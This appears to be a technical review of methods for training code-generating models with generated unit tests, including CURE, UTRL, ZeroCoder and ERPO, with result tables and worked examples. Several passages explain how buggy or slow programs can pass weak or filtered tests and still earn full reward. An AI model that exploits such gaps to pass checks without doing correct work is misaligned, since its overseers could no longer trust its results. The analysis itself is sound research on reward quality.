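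A generated test can be correct and still miss a bug, as one printed in the CURE paper does. The problem is to find the lowest total cost of splitting a list into three consecutive parts, where the cost of each part is its first number. The list's first number always counts, so the answer is that number plus the two smallest of the rest. ReasonFlux-Coder-14B, the larger model trained with CURE, wrote the test "`[2, 3, 4, 1]` gives 6", which is correct. But a program that wrongly adds the three smallest numbers in the whole list also returns 6. The example in the problem statement, `[1, 2, 3, 12]`, does not expose this bug either, because both methods give 6.

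A list that starts with its largest number would catch the bug. For `[5, 1, 2, 3]`, the correct answer is 8, but the wrong program returns 6. If the test writer tends to put a small number first, perhaps because the example does, sixteen of its tests may be no more likely to catch this bug than one.

Another of the model's tests has a similar weakness. In this problem, a program checks a row of devices in order and counts those that still have charge. Each device it counts drains all later ones by one unit. The test "`[1, 0, 2, 0, 3]` gives 3" is correct, but a program that ignores the draining and counts the numbers above zero also returns 3. In this case, though, that program fails the problem's own example.

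During training, programs with a bug like the one in the list-splitting program can earn as much reward as correct programs and become more common, while the wrong programs that the tests do catch become rarer. The average p_01 of the remaining wrong programs then rises, so a μ measured before training may be too optimistic later. CURE can adjust for this because it trains the model to write both code and tests, and rewards tests for catching the model's current mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe no further training of ReasonFlux-Coder-4B while its tests were used to reward the larger model, so the test writer probably could not adapt in that run.

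### A strong coder writing tests for a weak one

ReasonFlux-Coder-4B has less than a third as many parameters as the policy but is far better at programming. The table gives the percentage of programs or tests that were correct.

| Benchmark | Policy's programs before training | Policy's programs after 350 steps of CURE | Test writer's programs | Test writer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 36.4 | 47.5 | 74.6 | 84.6 |
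| MBPP | 76.3 | 78.5 | 89.5 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 33.5 | 40.5 | 74.9 | 86.8 |
| CodeContests | 25.6 | 32.1 | 54.6 | 72.2 |
| Codeforces | 7.3 | 12.1 | 30.9 | 65.8 |

On LiveCodeBench, the test writer solved 74.9% of the problems and the untrained policy solved 33.5%. Almost none of that lead came from CURE, since Qwen3-4B already scored 74.5%. The generated arm therefore tested whether a model that can solve most of the problems can write useful tests for one that cannot. A policy as capable as its test writer would be a harder case, because its remaining mistakes would more often be on problems where the test writer also gets the answer wrong or omits the input that would expose the mistake.

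Best-of-N results with other models support the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues used ReasonFlux-Coder-4B's tests to choose among 16 programs, GPT-4o-mini scored 5.5 points higher on average than with its own tests. GPT-4.1-mini, a much better coder, gained only 1.8 points, perhaps partly because it also writes better tests. But on all five benchmarks, GPT-4.1-mini solved fewer problems with a single program than ReasonFlux-Coder-4B did, so these results do not cover a coder stronger than its test writer either.

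A third arm could have used plain Qwen3-4B as the test writer. It codes about as well as ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, but far fewer of its tests are correct. If its tests had trained the policy equally well, the reference tests used in CURE would have been unnecessary, and the claim to need no labels would be much stronger. If they had done clearly worse, CURE's reference tests would explain part of the result. Another useful arm would have fine-tuned the policy directly on the stronger model's correct programs, to find out whether the policy learns anything from that model's tests that it would not learn from the programs.

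The short runs also limit what the comparison can show. Wang and colleagues plot CURE's training step by step, but for the comparison of rewards they report only the improvement after 150 steps, less than half the 350 they used for their main 14-billion-parameter model. Equal gains at that point could mean that both models would keep improving together, or that the one trained with generated tests improved quickly and had already levelled off.

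## Does a test writer trained against the policy close the gap?

The test writer in CURE's label-free run had finished its own training before it supplied rewards, so it probably never learned from the larger policy's mistakes. UTRL is meant to fix this by training the test writer and the policy in turns. In *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025), a policy trained this way solved 15.3% of a set of competition problems, compared with 15.9% for the same model trained on reference tests. Training the two models against each other may explain little of why the scores are close, because UTRL checks every generated test against a reference solution before using it to reward the policy, and the test writer seems to have had only 50 steps of training by the time the policy learned from its tests.

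### How the two models take turns

Both models start as copies of Qwen3-4B. They train on 15,249 TACO problems, each with a reference solution. UTRL does not use TACO's tests.

The test writer learns first. For each problem, the policy writes eight programs and the test writer writes a suite of twelve tests, reasoning about each input and its expected output before writing the test. The reference solution then runs on the whole suite. Tests that it passes count as valid, and the rest drop out. The main part of the test writer's reward, called the discrimination reward, is

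discrimination reward = programs that fail at least one valid test / programs sampled.

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with five tests and six programs. The reference solution passes the first, third and fifth tests, so only those three count. Four of the six programs fail at least one of them, which gives a reward of 4/6, or 0.667. A second test that catches the same four programs would add nothing, while one that catches a fifth program would raise the reward to 0.833. The test writer therefore has a reason to cover different bugs within a suite, whereas CURE rewards each test separately. (The formula printed in the paper contradicts this definition. It counts the programs that pass at least one valid test, which would favour the easiest tests. The paper's text and its example both use the definition above.)

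The other part, the validity reward, is the number of valid tests divided by the size of the suite or by twelve, whichever is larger. The suite in the example has three valid tests, so it gets 3/12, or 0.25. In training, the discrimination reward has a weight of 0.85 and the validity reward a weight of 0.15, so the suite would get about 0.60 in total.

Dividing by at least twelve stops the test writer from earning a high validity reward with very few tests. Without this minimum, a suite of two trivial tests copied from the problem statement would get the full validity reward of 1 instead of 0.17. When Lee and colleagues removed the minimum, the test writer ended up producing only a few trivial tests. When they removed the validity reward, more than half of its tests were invalid, compared with less than 35% under the full method.

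Next, the test writer stays fixed while the policy learns. The test writer writes a suite for each problem, the reference solution again removes the invalid tests, and a program's reward is the fraction of the remaining tests it passes. The test writer can then resume training on the improved policy's programs. Li and colleagues also trained ATGEN to catch bugs, but those bugs came from GPT-4o-mini, whereas UTRL's come from the policy that will later train on the tests.

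### What the reference solution removes

UTRL needs no reference tests, but it needs a trusted program for every problem to train both the test writer and the policy. It discards any generated test that this program fails, which protects the policy from the most damaging kind of bad test. Suppose the test writer produces three tests for the problem about the second-largest distinct number, "`[3, 3, 1]` gives 3", "`[1, 2, 3]` gives 2" and "`[5, 4]` gives 4". The reference solution returns 1 for the first input, so UTRL discards that test. Without the filter, the program with the sorting bug would have passed the test and every correct program would have failed it.

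However, the sorting bug passes both of the remaining tests and earns the full reward of 1. The filter removes tests with wrong expected outputs but cannot add missing cases, and in this example it removes the only input that exposes the bug. Changing that test's expected output from 3 to 1, which the reference solution had already computed, would have let the test catch the bug. HardTests and similar suites keep such inputs because they always take the expected output from the reference solution.

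UTRL discards invalid tests because its main aim is to train a test writer that works without a reference solution, and such a writer has to learn to predict outputs itself. For training a policy, however, it would have been better to correct the tests. If a third of them are invalid, a suite of twelve loses four. The lost tests are probably not a random sample, because an input that the test writer gets wrong is often one that a program would get wrong too.

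UTRL's tests probably also miss slow programs. Like AceCoder's, its test writer has to work out each answer itself, so it probably keeps to small inputs, and even a slow program rarely reaches UTRL's ten-second limit on those. A policy could therefore earn full reward for programs that a contest site would reject as too slow.

The filter can also keep tests with forbidden inputs, such as `[4, 4]`, if the expected output matches what the reference solution returns. A correct program that fails such a test counts as caught, which raises the discrimination reward. Neither part of the reward discourages such tests, so the test writer could learn to write more of them, though it is unclear whether this happened.

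### Four ways to train the same policy

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in four ways and evaluated each version on 945 other TACO problems, which have about 200 reference tests each. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem.

| Training | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | about 7.2 |
| Imitating the reference solutions | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with GPT-4o's tests | under 12 |
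| Reinforcement learning with UTRL's tests | 15.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with TACO's reference tests | 15.9 |

The untrained score is inferred from a separate experiment in an earlier version of the paper. Using UTRL's tests to choose among 32 of Qwen3-4B's programs gave 14.2%, 7.0 points better than not choosing, so the model must have scored about 7.2% by itself. Over that baseline, training with UTRL's tests gained 8.1 points and training with reference tests gained 8.7. UTRL recovered about 93% of the gain from reference tests, and the remaining 0.6 points amount to fewer than six problems.

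UTRL does less well on another measure in the earlier version, the average fraction of reference tests that a program passes. This was 0.391 after training with UTRL's tests and 0.423 after training with reference tests. The same calculation as before puts the untrained model at about 0.329, so UTRL recovered only two-thirds of the gain from reference tests. Both arms used the fraction of tests passed as the reward, so this measure is closer to what they were trained to do. It also draws on all 945 problems, while pass@1 depends on the 15% or so that the policy can solve. But a program that passes more tests is still not correct unless it passes all of them, and the reference arm may simply have become better at earning partial reward on problems it still could not solve.

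The reference arm's tests may also have been rather poor, because TACO's tests rejected many correct programs in *HARDTESTGEN*. The developers of *code r1*, an open-source project for this kind of training, kept only 10,000 of 26,000 TACO problems after checking them, and they list wrong tests among the possible sources of noise. Lee and colleagues excluded problems that lacked a reference solution or whose tests had an unsuitable format. They describe checking UTRL's tests against the reference solution, but not TACO's. If the reference arm trained on the tests as supplied, some of its rewards came from wrong tests while none of UTRL's did, and good reference tests would have achieved more than 15.9%.

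The same issue affects the comparison with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's tests recovered at most 55% of the gain, even though GPT-4o is far larger than UTRL's test writer. Lee and colleagues explain on their project page that GPT-4o's tests are strong but static, and that adaptive tests drive continued improvement. But the paper defines the reward in this arm as the pass rate on GPT-4o's tests and mentions no filter. If there was none, the policy lost reward for correct answers whenever GPT-4o got the expected output wrong. Running GPT-4o's tests through UTRL's filter would have shown how much of the difference comes from the test writer and how much from the reference solution.

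Training the policy to imitate the reference solutions halved its score. Lee and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. TACO's solutions also contain only code, so the policy may have learned to skip the reasoning it normally writes first. The solutions were much more useful for checking tests than as examples to imitate.

### Why the same tests do worse at choosing programs

UTRL's tests fall much further behind the reference tests in best-of-N than in training. Lee and colleagues measured the best-of-N gap with 32 programs per problem from each of two larger models. The table gives the share of problems for which the chosen program was correct.

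| Tests used to choose | Qwen3-8B's programs | Qwen3-14B's programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3 | 15.1 |
| UTRL (Qwen3-4B) | 14.9 | 17.3 |
| Reference tests | 20.3 | 24.2 |

UTRL's tests achieve 56% of the possible gain with Qwen3-8B's programs and 49% with Qwen3-14B's. When the smaller Qwen3-4B wrote the programs, UTRL's tests still trailed reference tests, at 14.5% to 20.2%, so the larger models are not the cause of the gap.

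One reason is that the same reference tests select the program and grade it. Selection therefore succeeds whenever at least one of the 32 programs passes them all, so 20.3% is the highest score any tests could reach. Reference tests have no such advantage in training, because the policy must solve the evaluation problems without them. The reference arm's 15.9% is also well below the 20.2% that Qwen3-4B reaches with perfect selection before any training. Both arms may therefore have been limited more by how much a small model can learn in about 300 steps than by their tests.

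Choosing a single correct program, as best-of-N must, is also harder than giving correct programs a higher reward on average. Suppose one of 32 programs is correct and each of the others has a 10% chance of passing every test. On average, about three wrong programs tie with the correct one, and a random choice among the tied programs finds it only about 30% of the time. Under the all-tests-pass reward, the same tests give correct programs 1 and wrong programs 0.1 on average, a gap 90% as large as with perfect tests. That makes them nearly ideal for training, at least until the policy learns to produce wrong programs that pass.

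The filter probably adds to the difference. Lee and colleagues mention no filter for best-of-32, and one would make little sense there, because anyone who has a reference solution doesn't need to choose among 32 attempts. Without a filter, a wrong test can rank a buggy program above a correct one, which UTRL's filter prevents in training.

Training also depends on how the tests rank wrong programs. A policy that solves 7% of problems will often produce a group with no correct program in it. The fraction-passed reward then favours whichever wrong program passes the most tests, and generated tests work as well as reference tests if they put the programs in the same order. To measure this, Lee and colleagues took 128 programs per problem from four models, scored each program with both sets of tests, and computed the rank correlation between the scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means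 no relation. It was 0.794 for UTRL's tests, 0.726 for GPT-4o's and 0.528 for those of untrained Qwen3-4B. (One passage of the paper still gives 0.741 for UTRL, a figure from an earlier version.)

GPT-4.1's tests had a correlation of 0.800, slightly higher than UTRL's, but best-of-N selection with them produced a correct program less often. Best-of-N depends on whether the tests can distinguish correct programs from almost correct ones, while the correlation also counts the many comparisons between plainly wrong programs.

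UTRL and CURE differ in the same way. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with UTRL on the 4,500 problems used for CURE and compared it with the version trained with CURE. The correlations were nearly equal, at 0.593 and 0.576, but using UTRL's tests to choose among Qwen3-8B's attempts yielded a correct program 14.1% of the time, compared with 9.7% for CURE's tests. This fits the discrimination reward, which rises only when a test catches a program that the rest of the suite would miss.

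### How much the contest added

The first round of training raised the test writer's discrimination reward on the evaluation problems by only about 0.02, and the reward levelled off at 0.626 after about 50 steps. Lee and colleagues then trained the policy for 330 steps (370 in an earlier version of the paper). The test writer's reward dropped to 0.375 because errors in the improved policy's programs were harder to catch. A second round of training raised it to 0.447, and the resulting tests were better at choosing programs than those from the first round. A third round brought no notable improvement. Lee and colleagues suggest that a larger test writer could keep improving for longer.

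This schedule casts doubt on the claim that adaptive tests drove the policy's improvement. The policy appears to have reached 15.3% in a single stretch of training with a fixed test writer, which had learned only from the untrained policy's programs. The second round came afterwards, so it could not have helped the policy in the main comparison. In this respect, the experiment is closer to CURE's label-free run than to one where the policy and test writer keep training against each other, though UTRL's test writer learned from programs by the same model.

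The gain of 0.02 is also small for training the policy. The discrimination reward ignores invalid tests, so it measures the same filtered suites that reward the policy. By this measure, filtered tests from the untrained Qwen3-4B would have caught about 61% of the policy's initial programs, compared with 63% after the test writer's training. The training may have helped in ways that this average doesn't reflect, such as by leaving more valid tests in each suite or catching subtler bugs that become common later. But the policy might have achieved much of its improvement with an untrained test writer and a reference solution to filter its tests.

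The drop from 0.626 to 0.375 also roughly shows how many wrong programs the tests miss. Before training, about 37% of the policy's programs passed every valid test, but only about 7% were correct. After training, about 63% passed and 15% were correct. So roughly four-fifths of the passing programs were wrong before training and three-quarters after. These shares may be too high, because a suite with no valid tests catches nothing and the reference tests can reject correct programs. Still, most of the programs that earned full reward from UTRL's tests were probably wrong. Yet the policy gained nearly as much in pass@1 as it did with reference tests, perhaps because a wrong program that passes every generated test is usually closer to a correct one than a program that fails several.

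Lee and colleagues also applied UTRL to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After 50 training steps, the share of problems on which its tests selected a correct program from Qwen3-8B's attempts rose from 7.7% to 11.9%. UTRL can improve a test writer outside the Qwen family, but this experiment did not train a policy on the tests. A run that rewards the policy with filtered tests from an untrained test writer would show directly whether training the test writer helps the policy. Another run could continue training the policy with the second-round test writer, which has learned from the policy's more recent mistakes.

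## Can a model that writes its own tests match training on reference tests?

ZeroCoder, the method of Fan and colleagues, can train a model without reference tests or the reference solutions that UTRL needs. One model writes both the programs and the tests, and a selection rule based on the pattern of passes and failures determines which programs are rewarded. Without any labels, the best runs finished between 0.8 and 3.4 points behind training on reference tests, depending on the model. A version that uses ten labelled problems came within a point of training on reference tests on all three models and finished slightly ahead on one.

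### Choosing programs from a table of passes

For each problem, the model samples eight programs and eight tests, and every program runs on every test. A selection rule uses the 64 passes and failures to pick a group of programs that are probably correct, along with the tests they pass. The selected programs receive the reward.

A smaller table shows how the rules differ. For the problem about the second-largest distinct number, suppose the model writes four programs, of which two are correct, one has the sorting bug, and one returns the second item of the list as given. It also writes five tests, two of which have the wrong expected output because the model counted repeated numbers more than once.

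| Program | `[3, 3, 1]` gives 1 | `[5, 1, 4]` gives 4 | `[1, 2, 3]` gives 2 | `[3, 3, 1]` gives 3 (wrong) | `[5, 2, 5]` gives 5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program A | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Correct program B | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Sorting bug | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Returns the second item | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The simplest rule, MaxPass, selects the programs that pass the most tests. In this example, it selects only the program with the sorting bug, which passes four tests while the correct programs pass three. Only that program gets a reward of 1, so GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73 and each correct program −0.58, the same advantages they would get if the only test were a wrong one.

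CodeT, a rule from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), also takes agreement between programs into account. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass. The two correct programs score 2 × 3 = 6, the sorting bug 1 × 4 = 4, and the last program 1 × 2 = 2, so CodeT selects the correct pair. The rule assumes that wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways and so rarely agree. It was designed for best-of-N, where choosing among 100 programs per problem raised the HumanEval score of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%.

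The third rule, B4, comes from Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, and treats the choice as a problem in Bayesian statistics. It uses the same groups as CodeT. For each group, it supposes that the programs in it are the correct ones, that the tests they pass are right, and that all other programs and tests are wrong. It then scores how plausible the whole table would be. With N programs and M tests, a group of x programs that pass y tests scores

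B(n₁ + 1, m₁ − n₁ + 1) × B(n₀ + 1, m₀ − n₀ + β) × B(x + α, N − x + 1) × B(y + α, M − y + 1).

B is the Beta function, which for whole numbers is B(a, b) = (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)!. The programs outside the group run m₁ times on supposedly right tests and pass n₁ times, and they run m₀ times on supposedly wrong ones and pass n₀ times. The settings α and β express prior beliefs. A larger α favours groups with more programs and more tests, and a larger β means a stronger belief that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests.

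For the correct pair in the table, x is 2 and y is 3. The other two programs pass three of their six runs on the right tests and three of their four on the wrong ones. Chen, Hong and colleagues work through a table with the same pattern of passes, setting both α and β to 10. The correct pair scores 1.20 × 10⁻¹² and the program corresponding to the sorting bug scores 1.15 × 10⁻¹³, so B4 selects the correct pair, whose score is about ten times higher.

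However, the answer depends on the settings. With α at 1,000 and β at 10,000, the same formula gives the sorting bug a score about 58 times that of the correct pair, mostly because β is large. A large β treats a wrong program passing a wrong test as almost impossible, and this has happened three times if the pair is correct but only twice if the sorting bug is correct. The assumption is usually sound, since a wrong program has to make the same mistake as a wrong test to pass it. Chen, Hong and colleagues tested five models on HumanEval and found that this was rare on most problems. But the assumption is poor when one model writes both the programs and the tests and misreads the problem the same way each time. ZeroCoder also seems to use these extreme-looking settings. Fan and colleagues train with two fixed versions, B4(4,3) and B4(5,3), and the numbers appear to be the powers of ten for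 β and α.

None of these rules helps once a bug becomes more common than the correct answer. Suppose a second copy of the sorting bug replaces correct program B. MaxPass still selects the bug. CodeT now scores the bug 2 × 4 = 8 and the remaining correct program 3, and B4 scores the bug more than 17,000 times higher, even with α and β at 10. Chen, Hong and colleagues prove more generally that, as the model samples more programs, CodeT's chance of error approaches zero if correct programs are common enough and one if they are too rare. They also prove that MaxPass improves with more correct tests and gets worse with more wrong programs.

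Computing B4's probabilities more exactly would probably not help. B4 simplifies the calculation by assuming that the programs in a group are either all correct or all incorrect. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, compared this with an exact calculation on tables from existing collections of programs and tests. At the default settings, the two methods selected the same programs in all 2,421 comparisons, and in another 4,035 on a separate collection. Across 80 settings, the exact calculation changed only 85 of 107,600 selections in that second collection. The tables did not come from ZeroCoder's training, but the result suggests B4's mistakes come mainly from its priors or poor tests.

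### Rewarding tests that catch altered programs

The model also has to learn to write better tests. Rewarding it only for tests that the selected program passes would favour easy ones, so ZeroCoder also rewards tests that reject mutants, which are slightly altered versions of that program. It makes about 13 mutants per sample on average. A schedule balances the two rewards during training.

Suppose the selected program removes duplicates, sorts the list, and returns the second item from the end. One mutant might return the second item from the start, and another the third from the end. The test "`[1, 2, 3]` gives 2" catches only the mutant that returns the third from the end, because 2 is second from both ends. The test "`[5, 1, 4, 2]` gives 4" catches both mutants, so it gets a higher reward.

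In CURE and UTRL, the wrong programs that a test has to catch are the policy's own failed attempts. ZeroCoder has no trusted way to identify failed attempts, so it makes small edits to the selected program, since most small edits to a correct program produce a wrong one. These edits may not resemble a model's own mistakes, which often come from misreading the problem. Also, if the selected program has the sorting bug, the model earns a reward for writing tests that match its buggy output.

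### Three models and 150 training steps

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 150 steps on problems from the APPS training set. They ran Qwen3-4B without its usual long reasoning to save computation. Before training, they removed problems whose tables had too low a rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in a table. When every program passes the same tests, the rank is at most 1 and no rule can tell the programs apart.

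Each step used 32 problems, so a whole run went through about 4,800 problems, counting repeats, and computed rewards for about 38,000 programs. This is a fairly short run, but each problem took a lot of computation. With the 7-billion-parameter model, a step took almost ten minutes, and more than four-fifths of that time was spent running programs against tests and mutants.

Two baselines trained the policy on generated tests without a selection rule and without training the tester. In one, the untrained model wrote a fixed set of tests for each problem in advance. In the other, it wrote fresh tests during training. Both used the all-tests-pass reward. The reference arm rewarded programs for passing all the tests that come with APPS.

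The table gives the share of problems solved with a single program, averaged over six scores. LiveCodeBench, MBPP and Codeforces contribute one score each, and APPS contributes three, one for each difficulty level.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Fixed tests written in advance | 17.1 | 29.6 | 31.1 |
| Fresh tests from an untrained tester | 16.6 | 30.3 | 32.9 |
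| ZeroCoder, best label-free rule | 20.2 | 34.6 | 39.8 |
| ZeroCoder, recalibrated rule (ten labelled problems) | 21.1 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
| Reference arm | 21.6 | 35.4 | 43.2 |

The averages give equal weight to scores from very different numbers of problems. The easiest and hardest levels of APPS have only 60 problems each, so solving one more problem in either level raises the average by almost 0.3 points. Fan and colleagues report their gains as relative percentages, so their 21.6% improvement for the 7-billion-parameter model is a rise of 7.5 points, from 34.7 to 42.2. The model gained 15 points on the easiest APPS problems but only 1.3 on MBPP, where it already solved 83.6% of problems before this training.

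### Why the baselines do so badly

Training on tests from an untrained tester lowered the average in every case, although by only 0.1 points for Qwen3-4B with fresh tests. Fan and colleagues argue that this happens because the policy improves while the tester does not, so the tests can no longer distinguish correct programs from plausible wrong ones.

The all-tests-pass reward may be as much the cause. On MBPP, 69% of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's tests had the right expected output. If tests on the training problems were equally accurate and their errors independent, a correct program would pass all eight only about 5% of the time. The policy would receive almost no reward for correct programs from the first step, before it could outgrow its tests. A selection rule avoids this because it can select a program that fails some tests. In the example table, CodeT selects the correct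 pair even though it fails two of five tests.

ZeroCoder has a selection rule as well as a trained tester, and the baseline with fresh tests has neither, so comparing the two does not isolate the value of training the tester, although Fan and colleagues present it that way. The training problems may also differ. The baselines share ZeroCoder's sampling settings, but it is unclear whether they share its filter. A run that combined CodeT's rule with an untrained tester would be a better baseline.

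The results for Qwen3-4B suggest that such a run might do quite well, because label-free training with CodeT's rule raised the policy's average by 4.2 points while the model's tests hardly improved. The share of its tests that were correct rose from 99.4% to 99.7% on LiveCodeBench and from 72.4% to 74.9% on MBPP. The share of mutants that the average test caught fell from 9.3% to 8.3% on LiveCodeBench and rose from 18.0% to 18.3% on MBPP. The selection rule or the filter seems a more likely cause of the policy's gain than a better tester.

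Training did change the other two models' tests. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training with CodeT's rule raised the share of correct tests on LiveCodeBench from 17.5% to 67.2%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the run with the best label-free coding score lowered test accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 84.4% to 75.2%, but the average test caught more than three times as many mutants as before training.

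Without the reward for catching mutants, the recalibrated version's average fell from 42.2 to 35.3 for the 7-billion-parameter model, losing nearly all of its improvement over the untrained model. The average fell less for the other two models, from 21.1 to 19.2 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.8 to 33.3 for Qwen3-4B. All these runs still had ten labelled problems and a recalibrated selection rule, so those two together gave the largest model little improvement. For Qwen3-4B, removing the mutant reward also lowered the average test-writing score to 45.8, below the untrained model's 49.8. The mutants may have helped that model by keeping its tests from getting worse.

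### What ten labelled problems add

The best label-free scores in the table slightly overstate label-free performance because each comes from the best of four selection rules, chosen after seeing the results. Someone without trusted tests could not make that choice. For the 7-billion-parameter model, B4(4,3) scored 39.8, CodeT and B4(5,3) both scored 36.3, and MaxPass scored 35.1, for an average of 36.9. For the two smaller models, the averages were 19.4 and 34.1, closer to the best scores of 20.2 and 34.6.

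The gap between B4(4,3) and B4(5,3) is surprisingly large, since they seem to differ only by a factor of ten in β. Either the choice of settings matters a great deal during training, or two runs can differ by several points by chance.

Fan and colleagues adjust B4's settings, α and β, during training. They set aside ten problems that have reference solutions and reference tests. Before each training step, the current model writes programs and tests for these ten, and B4 selects a program for each problem under each of 80 combinations of α and β. The combination whose selected programs most often pass the reference tests is then used to set the rewards for the other problems in that step. Ten problems allow only eleven possible scores, so many of the 80 combinations must tie. Even so, using 50 or 100 such problems improved results little further. The procedure takes only 2% of the training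 time.

The ten problems also supply rewards directly. On these, a program gets a reward of 1 if it passes all the reference tests, and the model's tests are rewarded for agreeing with the reference solution and rejecting altered versions of it. If each of the ten comes up as often as any other problem, together they account for about 1% of the rewards or less.

To separate these two uses, Fan and colleagues also gave the ten problems to the fixed selection rules, which could use them only for rewards. With the best fixed rule, the three models scored 19.7, 33.8 and 37.4, in order of size. Recalibration added 1.4, 2.0 and 4.8 points to these scores. This is good evidence that the labels help mainly by improving the selection, which affects every other problem.

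In the same experiment, scores were sometimes lower with the ten labelled problems than with no labels. All four fixed rules scored about a point lower with Qwen3-4B, and B4(4,3) dropped from 39.8 to 37.1 with the 7-billion-parameter model. A few correct labels are unlikely to do harm, so differences of this size may be chance, and the 39.8 in particular looks like the result of a lucky run.

### What the reference arm was trained to do

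The recalibrated version scored half a point below the reference arm with the smallest model, 0.4 points above it with Qwen3-4B, and one point below it with the largest. However, the reference arm also trains the model to write tests, because it handles every problem the way ZeroCoder handles its ten labelled ones.

This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, since both arms spend part of their training on writing tests. But it doesn't show how well the policy would have done if it had trained only to write programs, with reference tests as the reward, which is the usual alternative. Learning to write tests could help a model write programs, because both require understanding the problem. It could also use up capacity that a small model needs for writing programs. So an arm that only wrote programs might have scored higher or lower than 21.6, 35.4 and 43.2.

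*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) estimated from a manual check that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. If that estimate is even roughly right for these models, the reference arm often rewarded wrong programs, and better reference tests might have widened its lead.

### Selected programs that fail the official tests

Fan and colleagues also measured how often ZeroCoder rewards wrong programs during training. They took 300 random training problems and, at each checkpoint, calculated the share of selected programs that failed the official tests. This share would be zero for the reference arm, which rewards only programs that pass those tests.

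The share fluctuated under the fixed rules and sometimes rose as training went on, but it stayed consistently lower under the recalibrated rule. Fan and colleagues call the decline in a fixed rule's accuracy "selector drift". They explain that the model that writes the programs and tests changes, while the rule's assumptions about their reliability stay the same.

If the policy is improving, this share should fall, because more of the programs in each group should be correct and even a rule that picked at random should make fewer mistakes. If it rises despite the improvement, the rule must be getting worse at telling programs apart, or the tests must be providing less information. Plotting the share of selected programs that fail the official tests next to the share of all sampled programs that fail them would show how much the rule improves on random selection at each checkpoint.

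The measurement probably understates the number of wrong programs that earn the reward, because the official tests miss bugs too. It also leaves out correct programs that the rule fails to select. For example, a rule that selected one correct program and ignored six others would make no mistakes by this measure, but GRPO would still give all six a negative advantage. The measurement covers only the generated arms' selections on training problems, so it cannot show whether their mistakes carried over to the final policies.

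### A comparison with public tests

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, compared a label-free reward with trusted tests in test-time training, where a model trains on the problems it has to solve without seeing their answers. In one arm, the model trained on each problem's public tests, which are correct but incomplete. No arm used the full official tests for training.

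The label-free reward does not need expected outputs. The model writes ten inputs for each problem, and training also uses the example inputs from the problem statement. Sixteen programs run on each input, and a program's reward is the share of inputs on which it gives the most common output. This avoids tests with wrong expected outputs, but it still rewards wrong outputs when most of the programs share a bug.

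Four versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, again without long reasoning, give these results on LiveCodeBench:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| GRPO with the agreement reward | 27.8 | 26.3 |
| GRPO with public tests | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| Modified update with the agreement reward | 36.7 | 35.1 |

With the same update rule, the public tests raised Qwen3-4B's score by 7.8 points and the agreement reward raised it by only 1.8. Averages over three repeated runs were almost the same, and scores varied by less than half a point between runs, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The agreement reward also lowered the chance that at least one of 16 programs was correct, from 34.4% to 30.9%, so the policy had become more consistent without learning to solve more problems.

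Agreement was much better at identifying wrong programs than correct ones. Among Qwen3-4B's programs that agreed with the majority on at most half of the inputs, 92% failed the hidden tests. But 44% of those that agreed with the majority on every input failed too. In one problem, a program has to add up powers of a number and print "inf" if the total exceeds one billion. All sixteen programs agreed on all ten inputs, none of which had a total just above the limit. But when the total was 1,073,741,823, two programs printed it instead of "inf".

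The modified update, called ERPO, therefore ignores the half of each group that agrees most and only makes the remaining programs less likely. It also limits how random the policy's choices can become, because a policy that only learns what to avoid can spread its attempts too widely. ERPO did better than GRPO rewarded with public tests, but the two differ in update rule as well as reward. Applying a similar update to the public-test reward would show whether agreement had made up for the missing expected outputs.

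Results on other problems suggest that much of ERPO's gain has little to do with checking particular answers. After ERPO training on LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-4B solved 42.1% of CodeContests problems, up from 25.1%. Training on the CodeContests problems themselves brought it to 41.6%. The model may have learned a better general way of writing programs, such as working through a problem before answering, which it could already do but rarely did without its long reasoning. With public tests instead, training on CodeContests raised the CodeContests score to 40.1%, but training on LiveCodeBench raised it only to 26.2%.

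ZeroCoder also learns from agreement, but it makes the selected programs more likely, the part of the update that Xu and colleagues found unreliable. It may suffer less because it also uses generated expected outputs as evidence and filters out problems with too little variety. Its best label-free runs with Qwen3-4B gained 2.4 points on a different selection of LiveCodeBench problems, not much more than the 1.8 points from GRPO with agreement alone. Most of the improvement in those runs' overall average came from APPS and Codeforces. Fan and colleagues report only averages for training on reference tests, so it is unclear whether reference tests would have brought a larger gain on LiveCodeBench, as public tests did for Xu and colleagues.

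## How large is the remaining gap?

UTRL's policy finished 0.6 points behind the policy trained on reference tests, which had gained 8.7 points. ZeroCoder's smallest policy, with ten labelled problems, finished half a point behind, but reference tests had raised the score by only 3.6 points in that case. The shortfall was therefore about 7% of the gain from reference tests for UTRL and about 14% for ZeroCoder.

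The share of gain recovered puts such results on one scale:

share = (generated arm − untrained model) / (reference arm − untrained model).

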